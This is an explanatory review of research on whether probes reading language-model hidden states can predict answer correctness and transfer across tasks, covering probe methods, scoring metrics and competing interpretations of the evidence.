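# Do uncertainty signals inside language models generalise across tasks?

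## What an uncertainty signal is and how its transfer is tested

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty signal is anything inside the model, or in the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, that predicts whether its answer is right. With a reliable signal, a user could check the doubtful answers, and a program built around the model could look up a fact or pass the question to a person. The usual tool for finding such a signal is a probe, a small classifier that takes numbers from inside the model and returns a score.

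Probes often do well on new questions from the dataset they were trained on but worse on other datasets, sometimes no better than chance. Researchers disagree about why. One view is that each kind of task has its own uncertainty signal. Another is that models have a signal shared across tasks, but a probe picks up features of its training data along with it. A third is that part of the signal carries over to new tasks and part does not. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. Most of these have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest have about 70 billion. The strongest current models may behave differently.

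### From hidden states to a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation. A question of N tokens in a model of L layers yields a grid of N × L hidden states. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) search this grid for signs of confidence. Each hidden state has 2,560 entries in Google's Gemma-3-4B and 3,584 in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Most probes read a single hidden state, so the experimenter has to choose a layer and a token position. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that early layers predict success on trivia questions poorly and that predictive performance levels off around the middle of the stack.

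The standard recipe has five steps, and Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, follow it closely:

1. Collect questions with known answers, for instance from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.
2. Let the model answer each one, usually by taking the most probable token at every step, and save the hidden state at the chosen layer and position.
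3. Compare each answer with the reference answer and label it right or wrong.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state, leaving the language model itself unchanged.
5. Test the classifier on questions it did not see during fitting.

The classifier is usually logistic regression. For a hidden state h it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w · h multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) over the training examples, where y is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confident mistakes add the most to this average. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, add a penalty on the size of w, a common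 guard against fitting quirks of the training set.

Since w has as many entries as h, it is also a direction in the space of hidden states. Cohen and colleagues call it the uncertainty direction. The score depends only on how far h lies along w.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a simpler method that skips the fitting. They average the hidden states for questions the model gets right, average those for questions it gets wrong, and subtract the second average from the first to get w. With m as the midpoint between the two averages, the score is

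s(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

which measures how far h lies towards the "right" side. This mean-difference direction needs little data. In their tests 160 labelled questions already gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

Labelling affects every later step. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out that a grader can check whether the reference supports an answer or whether the answer is factually correct. An answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the first check but passes the second. The choice of grader also changes the probe. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) got higher scores from probes trained on a language model's judgements than from probes trained on word-overlap labels.

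The method is usually traced to Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained a small neural network on hidden states that two language models computed while reading true and false statements. In each test, the network classified statements on a topic left out of its training. It was right on average 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model.

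### Four different targets

Papers on "uncertainty", "truthfulness" and "knowing" often train probes on different labels, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The target in the recipe above is **the correctness of the model's own answer**. This label depends on the model as well as the question, because a stronger model gets some questions right that a weaker one gets wrong.

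**Truth of a supplied statement.** The experimenter writes the text and the model only reads it. One of Azaria and Mitchell's false examples is "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". The label depends only on whether the sentence is true, so a weak model and a strong one get identical labels, though neither may ever have produced the sentence unprompted.

**Spread of the model's possible answers.** In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking for the capital of France three times. One model answers Paris every time, while another answers Naples, Rome and Berlin. To measure this spread, they sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is zero when all the answers have the same meaning and rises as they spread across groups. Computing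 it doesn't require an answer key, so this target is easy to label.

An uncertainty signal does not directly measure whether an answer is correct. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) defines output consistency on a multiple-choice question with M options as 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is correct. If that option is wrong, the model's accuracy, which the paper defines as the probability it gives to the correct option, is 0.01. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers by both uncertainty and correctness, so that confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers fall into separate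 groups.

**Answerability of the question.** Some questions have no answer the model could be expected to give. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a maths problem with a missing quantity, a question about a passage that lacks the requested fact, and a question nobody can settle, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Wagner (2026) argues in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that a single confidence threshold mixes up answering a sound question wrongly with answering one the model should have declined.

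The terminology can be confusing because Chen and colleagues call a question "answerable" when the model answers it correctly, so their "answerability" label actually measures correctness. A probe can transfer between two datasets with the same kind of label but fail when the kind of label changes, so researchers who make a claim about transfer have to state which labels they trained and tested the probe on.

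### Before the answer or after it

The token position determines how much text the model has processed when the probe reads its hidden state. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the question but not begun to answer, so a probe there can flag a question before the model generates a long answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probe at this position, as does *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026). Azizian and colleagues probe at the end of the output, where the hidden state can also reflect the words the model generated. Kossen and colleagues test both positions.

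Measuring confidence before the answer tests something different from measuring it afterwards. Yax and colleagues ask for confidence before the answer because they want to know whether the model has the knowledge, rather than whether it can check an answer already given. Even within one dataset, a probe may fail when it is applied at a different position in the text. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on TriviaQA at an added true/false evaluation token and then applied, without retraining, at the end of the text with no such token. For Gemma-2-2b, a small neural-network probe stayed well above chance. For Llama-3.2-3b, transfer fell to near chance, and for Qwen-2.5-3b, no probe gave a significant result. If a study changes both the dataset and the position, its results can't show which change made a probe fail.

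### Scoring a probe

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The scores 0.9 and 0.7 are higher than all three wrong answers' scores, and 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, giving an AUROC of about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

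Some studies, including that of Cohen and colleagues, report plain accuracy, which depends on a cut-off. With the six answers above, calling everything over 0.5 "right" gives 4 correct verdicts out of 6. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 gives 5 out of 6, though the scores and the AUROC are unchanged. Accuracy also overstates how good a probe is when one label is much more common than the other. If a model gets 90% of the questions wrong, a rule that always predicts "wrong" is 90% accurate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only the accuracy a probe gains over always guessing the more common label.

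AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Halving all six scores leaves it at 0.89, although the highest score is then only 0.45. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of answers scored around 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from this agreement. Answers are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between mean score and success rate in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Srey and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. If a probe scores 50 answers at 0.9 and 40 of them are right, the gap in that bin is 0.1. If it scores another 50 at 0.3 and 15 are right, the gap in that bin is zero, and the ECE over all 100 answers is 0.05.

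Logistic regression returns a number between 0 and 1 that we can try to read as a probability. The mean-difference score isn't on that scale, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't present it as a probability.

### The transfer matrix

To test transfer, researchers train one probe on each dataset and run every probe on every dataset without refitting. The results form a grid. Its diagonal holds the ordinary within-dataset scores, computed on held-out questions, and every other cell is a transfer test. With TriviaQA, the science questions of SciQ and the school maths problems of GSM8K, the grid looks like this:

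| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | within-dataset | same-task | cross-task |
| SciQ | same-task | within-dataset | cross-task |
| GSM8K | cross-task | cross-task | within-dataset |

Cohen and colleagues put the training datasets in the rows of the table, while Azizian and colleagues put them in the columns.

Same-task transfer means another dataset of the same kind, and cross-task transfer means a different kind of task, but there is no agreed boundary between them. Srey and colleagues define tasks by answer format (short answer, yes/no verification or multiple choice), so moving from TriviaQA to SciQ counts as same-task transfer. Jafar and colleagues test cross-task transfer by moving from open medical questions to questions about a supplied passage. Azizian and colleagues treat each of their seven datasets as a separate task,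 even though several contain general-knowledge questions. When papers report that a signal fails across tasks, the tasks can therefore differ a little or a lot.

Testing a probe without refitting also requires keeping the data preparation fixed. Many probes first rescale each entry of the hidden state by its average and spread in the training set. Kamiński and colleagues freeze that rescaling along with the weights, since recomputing it on the new dataset would let the probe adapt to the test questions.

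A probe may score low on a new dataset because it transferred badly or because the dataset is hard for any probe. Jafar and colleagues separate these causes with two differences. The source drop is the probe's score on its original dataset minus its score on the new one. The target drop is the score of a probe trained on the new dataset minus the original probe's score there. In their medical data, a probe trained on MedQuAD, a collection built from health-information pages, scores 0.837 on MedQuAD and 0.808 on AfriMed-QA, a set of African clinical questions. A probe trained on AfriMed-QA scores 0.846 there. The source drop is 0.029 and the target drop is 0.037, so the MedQuAD probe transferred well.

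Comparing a transferred probe with one trained on the target dataset can be misleading. On MedRedQA, which is drawn from patient forums, the probe trained on that dataset scores 0.419, worse than chance, so a transferred probe could beat it and still perform poorly. The test set also contains only 8 wrong answers among 130, so a few changed rankings would move the score a lot.

Researchers also compare the probes themselves by calculating the cosine similarity of their weight vectors. For two vectors u and v, this is u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Azizian and colleagues apply the measure to fitted probes, and Kamiński and colleagues apply it to mean-difference directions.

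### What a general signal would have to do

A general confidence signal would have to rank right answers above wrong ones on tasks it wasn't trained on. Its scores would also have to be comparable across tasks, so that an answer scored 0.8 is about as likely to be right on a trivia question as on an algebra problem.

Most transfer matrices test only the ranking, but the scores can shift even when the ranking holds up reasonably well. Azaria and Mitchell saw this when they applied a classifier trained on supplied statements to 245 sentences written by the language model OPT-6.7B. Just under half of the sentences were true, but the classifier labelled about 70% as true. For the version that used the 28th layer, accuracy was 64% at the usual cut-off of 0.5. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71%.

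A probe can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. Suppose it scores two right trivia answers at 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.6, then scores two right algebra answers at 0.5 and 0.4 and two wrong ones at 0.3 and 0.2. Its AUROC is 1.0 within each task. A system with a single confidence threshold would pool all eight answers, and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The probe ranks both wrong trivia answers above both right algebra answers, so it correctly orders only 12 of the 16 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

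## The view that each task has its own uncertainty direction

Recalling a capital city and solving an algebra problem place different demands on a language model, and the model fails at them in different ways. It may never have learned the capital, or it may set up the equation correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake. The first view of why probes transfer badly is that these failures also leave different traces in the hidden state. A probe trained on trivia would learn to detect the trace of failed recall, which would be absent when the model gets an algebra problem wrong. This would explain why a probe scores well within a dataset and poorly elsewhere, even if nothing is wrong with the probe itself.

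### Transfer within a skill and failure outside it

Orgad, Toker and colleagues ran the first broad test of this view in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They trained an error detector on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The datasets included trivia, questions about film casts, pronoun puzzles, arithmetic word problems and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They used two versions each of Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

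These probes were strong, so weak probes are an unlikely explanation for the weak transfer. Orgad and colleagues placed them on the words that decide whether an answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, moving the probe from the last generated token to the answer itself raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on the arithmetic problems.

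Most AUROCs stayed above 0.5 when the team moved these probes to other datasets, but two choices made this a lenient test of general transfer. For each probe, the team used the layer and token position that worked best for the test dataset. They also took the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC as the score, so a probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, counted as 0.7, even though someone using it on a new task would not know to reverse it.

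The team then compared the transferred probes with a much simpler signal that requires no probe. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The signal was the lowest logit among the tokens of the answer. For the same Mistral model, it reached an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on arithmetic. Transferred probes rarely did better, and the exceptions were mostly between datasets that need similar skills. Probes transferred among datasets of factual recall, and among datasets of common-sense reasoning, such as pronoun puzzles and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness.

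The comparison with logits is a good test of whether a transferred probe is useful in practice, since the probe is hardly worth having if the output scores work as well without extra training. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents. If a model had a single internal confidence signal, that signal would probably affect its output scores too. A transferred probe and the logits might then do equally well because both follow the shared signal, and subtracting one score from the other would hide that signal.

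Cohen and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025, with 16 datasets in six groups:

| Group | Datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Common sense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA |
| Fact lookup and misleading questions | GranolaEntityQuestions, Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA |
| Questions with a list as the answer | QAMPARI, RoMQA |
| School science | ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K, ASDiv-A, SVAMP |
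| Code | HumanEval-X, MBPP |

They fitted a separate logistic-regression probe for every layer and every dataset, in nine models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Probes usually did better than chance on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 0.58 on GSM8K to 0.76 on RoMQA and GranolaEntityQuestions. To test transfer, they ran all the probes from a single layer on every dataset. In layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of Mistral-7B, most probes fell to near-random accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on.

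The exceptions were the fact-lookup datasets and the maths datasets, where a probe trained on one dataset often worked on others in the same group. Some of these probes matched or beat the probe trained on the test dataset itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, each of the three maths probes could predict errors on all three maths datasets. The claim that each task has its own direction therefore overstates what Cohen and colleagues found, unless "task" means something as broad as solving maths word problems.

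The scores in the paper's main table may be too high because the table gives only the best layer's result for each dataset. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate unless researchers choose the layer on separate questions. The transfer tests are less prone to this problem because every probe in a given test comes from the same layer.

The paper reports neither test-set sizes nor error bars, which is a harder problem. It argues that statistical errors are probably "negligible" because the study covers so many models and datasets, but adding datasets does not make the score on any one of them more precise. With 100 test questions, a measured accuracy of 0.65 has a 95% margin of about nine percentage points either way. Some test sets may have been small, because the value 0.750 appears in 8 of the table's 144 cells. That would be unlikely if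 every test set had hundreds of questions, but simple fractions such as three quarters come up often when there are only a few dozen. One cell is also below chance, with Llama-3.2-1B scoring 0.444 on GSM8K even at its best layer.

Cohen and colleagues also use 0.5 as the baseline for every dataset, which is too low when one label is more common. The pattern across the 240 pairs of different datasets is therefore more believable than the result for any single pair.

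Azizian and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting AUROC and averaging over five runs. They tested three models (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini) on seven datasets. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but did not transfer well from these to the biology questions of BioASQ or the maths problems of GSM8K and SVAMP. They got similar results at two layers and two token positions.

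These three studies read the hidden state at different points in the text and label answers differently, but all find that general-knowledge datasets share something that other datasets lack. That agreement is the best evidence for the view. However, many biology questions also ask for a fact, so a simple division between recall and reasoning does not explain why BioASQ stands apart. The subject or form of the questions may also matter.

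### Nearly perpendicular directions

Holders of this view also point to the probes' weight vectors. If two tasks used the same uncertainty direction, and both probes found it, the cosine similarity between the probes' weights would be close to 1. In layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, Cohen and colleagues found values near 0 for almost every pair of datasets, with the exception of a probe trained on all the datasets together. The paper's accuracy results for the same model come from layer 26, so readers can't match a pair's cosine similarity with its transfer score.

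Azizian and colleagues compared the similarity between probes with how well they transferred. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had one above 0.7. (The paper calls the lower values "near-orthogonal", but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, well short of perpendicular.) Across the 42 combinations of a training set and a different test set from their seven datasets, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59. Similarity between probes therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in how much performance drops (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

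The paper treats the difference in direction as the cause of the drop, but the correlation doesn't establish this. Similar questions in two datasets could produce both similar probes and good transfer, without one causing the other. The 42 points are also far from independent, since each probe appears in 12 of them.

The angle between two probes cannot fully explain how well they transfer. A trivia probe and a maths probe have a single cosine between them, but one may transfer better than the other. Orgad and colleagues saw such an imbalance between TriviaQA and their arithmetic problems and could not explain it.

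Azizian and colleagues next asked which entries of the hidden state the probes use. An ordinary probe gives some weight to all 3,584 entries in Qwen 2.5 7B, which makes two probes hard to compare. They therefore fitted sparse probes by adding this penalty to the usual logistic-regression loss:

λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₅₈₄|)

The penalty grows with each nonzero weight, so fitting sets most weights to exactly zero and keeps only those that improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The sparse probes predicted errors about as well as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of datasets, the two probes shared less than 15% of the entries they used, but for TriviaQA and Natural Questions they shared more than 30%. Again, transfer was good between the datasets with the most similar probes.

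The last piece of geometric evidence is a plot of the hidden states themselves. The team made it with t-SNE, a method that places points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours close. Biology and maths formed separate clusters, and the general-knowledge datasets partly mixed. The hidden states separated more by task than by whether the answer was right.

That picture shows that hidden states carry a lot of information about the task, as expected, because the model has to process a question's subject and format to answer it. The tasks could still share an uncertainty direction. Suppose every trivia answer sits near x = 0 on a plot and every maths answer near x = 10, and that in both groups right answers have y = 1 and wrong ones y = 0. The two groups are far apart, but the direction (0, 1) separates right answers from wrong ones in both.

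### Evidence that changed with a revision

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) originally reported some of the clearest evidence for separate directions. The current version, now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, has different conclusions.

In the original version, the team studied supplied answers in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a mean-difference direction from just 50 questions, each with one right answer and several wrong ones. They then answered new multiple-choice questions by choosing the option that scored highest along that direction.

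They compared directions from three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, which has science questions; the high-school biology part of MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge; and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. No pair had a cosine above about 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B no cosine was larger than 0.10. They then used the ARC direction on other benchmarks and compared it with choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. In the three smallest models, results depended on the benchmark:

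| Tested on | Direction from | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU biology | ARC-Challenge | +5 to +20 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | +5 to +13 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +38 to +45 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | ARC-Challenge | −11 to −27 |

One result in that version already fitted badly with the idea of separate directions for ARC and biology. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B the two directions were nearly perpendicular, but the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 points, while the direction computed from biology questions brought no improvement. The MMLU subjects supplied only 10 to 30 examples for computing a direction, and Armstrong and colleagues suspected that ambiguous examples had added noise. A noisy direction will also have a low cosine with almost any other, so the low cosine here may be weak evidence about how the model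 represents biology.

The original version also contained a failure that a change of skill doesn't explain, since ARC and TriviaQA both largely test knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most probable token at each step. They blamed the difference in format, because the ARC answers were short and supplied in advance, while the generated answers were often long sentences.

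The revised version covers 12 models and finds that directions from different knowledge benchmarks agree. Only the TruthfulQA direction remains nearly perpendicular to the others. The revision also drops the claim that hidden states give a better uncertainty signal than the model's output. On the knowledge benchmarks, the direction scored below the output in all 36 comparisons, whereas the original version had reported gains of up to 32 points. The paper so no longer supports separate directions for different areas of knowledge. It still suggests a much narrower distinction, between avoiding a common misconception and ordinary recall.

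### Layers, model size and further training

Directions that work for different tasks may appear at different depths in a model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied the related question of how models represent whether a statement is true. They found that the direction for truth emerges in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. This supports the view that tasks differ. However, a comparison at a single layer can measure one task's signal where it is clearest and another's before it has formed, so Poulis and colleagues argue that researchers need to probe many layers before deciding how general a direction is.

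Cohen and colleagues found the most reliable signals between the middle of the model's layers and three quarters of the way up. Between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, model size made little difference to how well errors could be predicted. Peak average accuracy was about 1.1 points lower for Llama-3.2-1B than for the larger Llama models, and the 3-billion and 8-billion versions barely differed.

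Cohen and colleagues report that probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B predicted errors better than probes on the original models, and that their accuracy peaked several layers earlier. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, which often include declining to answer when the model lacks the information. The paper reports similar gains for a version of Mistral-7B with a special "[IDK]" token, short for "I don't know". Its developers added the token to the vocabulary and changed the training objective so that the model learned to use it when uncertain.

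These gains come from curves that average over datasets at each layer. Averaging the 16 best-layer accuracies in the main table for each model gives a less consistent result:

| Model | Further training | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction tuning | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | instruction tuning | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | "[IDK]" token | 0.69 | 0.67 |

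Only Llama improves. The extra training may have spread the signal over more layers, or moved it to earlier ones, without making the best layer any better. The test-set sizes are unknown, so differences of two points could also be noise.

The transfer results matter more for the question of separate directions. Cohen and colleagues found that probes transferred better between datasets after both kinds of training. They describe this effect as unifying the types of uncertainty, and illustrate it with layer 15 of the instruction-tuned Llama. If that result holds up, how far the directions differ depends on how developers train the model as well as on the tasks.

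Instruction tuning does not remove the problem, however. Azizian and colleagues tested the same instruction-tuned Llama model and still found poor transfer to biology and maths. The two studies used different datasets, token positions and measures, so their results are compatible, and tuning may improve transfer but still leave it poor.

### From failed transfer to separate representations

All three main studies draw conclusions about the model's internals. Cohen and colleagues describe several "largely independent internal representations" of uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues reason that if models use different mechanisms for different tasks, each mechanism may involve a different notion of a true answer. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth", which they call "irreconcilable".

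If each task has its own uncertainty direction, a model has no single confidence representation for a probe to read. A system that needed confidence scores for many kinds of question would have to identify the kind of question first and then apply the matching probe. Orgad and colleagues think specialised probes could be useful in fields like medicine and law, where errors have serious consequences and the range of questions is narrower. Cohen and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between the representations may be one reason models produce false answers, but they do not test this hypothesis.

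The experiments support a narrower claim. Suppose one probe works on trivia but fails on maths, and a second probe works on maths. The second probe shows that the hidden states for maths problems contain information about errors, and the first probe's failure shows that its direction does not pick that information out. Neither result rules out a single direction that works for both tasks, because each probe was fitted only to separate right from wrong answers in its own dataset. Low cosines alone don't rule one out either, since probes with quite different weights can still draw on shared information. Azizian and colleagues tried to address this by training on mixtures of tasks, and still got poor results on tasks left out of the mixture.

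The inference also depends on the failure having no simpler cause. In several of these experiments, the answer format changed along with the skill, as when Armstrong and colleagues moved from supplied answers to generated ones. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that dataset-specific biases may have influenced their probes, and that they tested only linear probes and used correctness as a stand-in for uncertainty.

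Other researchers accept that probes can fail to transfer between tasks, but dispute that each task therefore has its own direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts work arguing for several distinct notions of truth, including that of Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues, with studies in which truth directions transferred well across subjects. It argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. A model could have some directions that work for many tasks and others that work for only a few. A failed transfer would then show that a probe had found one of the narrower directions.

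## The view that models carry a shared confidence signal

The second view is that models have a broad confidence direction as well as narrower ones, and that several studies have found at least part of the broad one. On this view, a model roughly estimates whether it can answer a question, and that estimate influences both the confidence it states and whether it answers at all. If so, a probe that finds the broad direction should keep working when the questions change.

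### An early test on unfamiliar tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models at Anthropic to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". For each TriviaQA question, a model generated 30 answers, and the share that were correct was the training target for P(IK). They added a new output at the last token of the question and trained it together with the rest of the model.

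They then tested the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on four tasks it had not seen in this training. For comparison, they trained another version on trivia and three of the four new tasks, leaving out only the GSM8K maths problems:

| Tested on | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
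| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25.

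The version trained only on trivia ranked questions better than chance on all four new tasks, and it did better on arithmetic than on trivia. Its probabilities were much less reliable. On arithmetic, its Brier score was more than four times that of the version that had seen arithmetic examples. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was worse than a constant 0.5 would get. Models were usually underconfident on tasks they had not trained on.

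A classifier like this might only be learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. In both cases the model that got the questions right had the higher average, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. But the differences are only five to seven percentage points, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the signal.

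P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, which is harder to explain by the question's difficulty. When the team asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the classifier had not been trained with such articles. On GSM8K, hints that led to the right answer raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong one.

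The main weakness of this evidence is that the team retrained the whole model, which could have created a signal the original model lacked or made a faint one much stronger. A linear probe avoids this problem because it does not change the model.

### A direction that predicts success before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a similar test with linear probes on six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a mean-difference direction from TriviaQA before the model had generated anything. Then they used it on five other datasets. Three ask for facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a given Olympic gold medal. The other two are simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K. The AUROCs were:

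| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
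| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

For four of the six models, the trivia direction ranked questions about cities and birth years about as well as it ranked trivia questions, or better. Results were weaker on questions about medals and close to chance on GSM8K.

The most useful comparison is with a classifier that doesn't use the model's hidden states. The team used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each question's text into numbers, then trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether a given language model would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, this classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. On cities, birth years and simple sums, the direction did better for every model. Patterns in wording and subject matter can therefore predict errors within one dataset, but they did not carry over well to new datasets, while something in the hidden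 states did.

The team also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. On TriviaQA and the three other factual datasets, the direction ranked questions better than stated confidence did in all six models. However, stated confidence was a weak baseline in the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B's stayed within 0.002 of chance on all four datasets.

On maths, the comparison came out differently for the largest model. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.913 on simple sums, against 0.835 for the direction, and 0.598 on GSM8K, against 0.499. The model could evidently draw on some information about its maths ability that the trivia direction missed. (The paper's text credits the direction with gains of 28 to 39 points over the best alternative on simple sums. Its own table gives gains of 16 to 35 points for five models and a loss of 8 for this one.)

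Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Questions that got this reply scored even lower along the direction than questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. But part of the effect may come from their method. They counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so these replies pulled the average for wrong answers towards them.

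For Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. This suggests a more specific interpretation, that the direction tracks how familiar the model is with a subject. Such a direction would transfer well between datasets about people and places but be of little use on a maths problem with several steps.

The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K has more than one possible cause. Arithmetic alone can't explain it, since the direction did well on simple sums. At least some of the information was present before the model began to answer, because a direction computed from GSM8K itself classified questions with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67. The trivia direction, with its original cut-off, got about 0.50.

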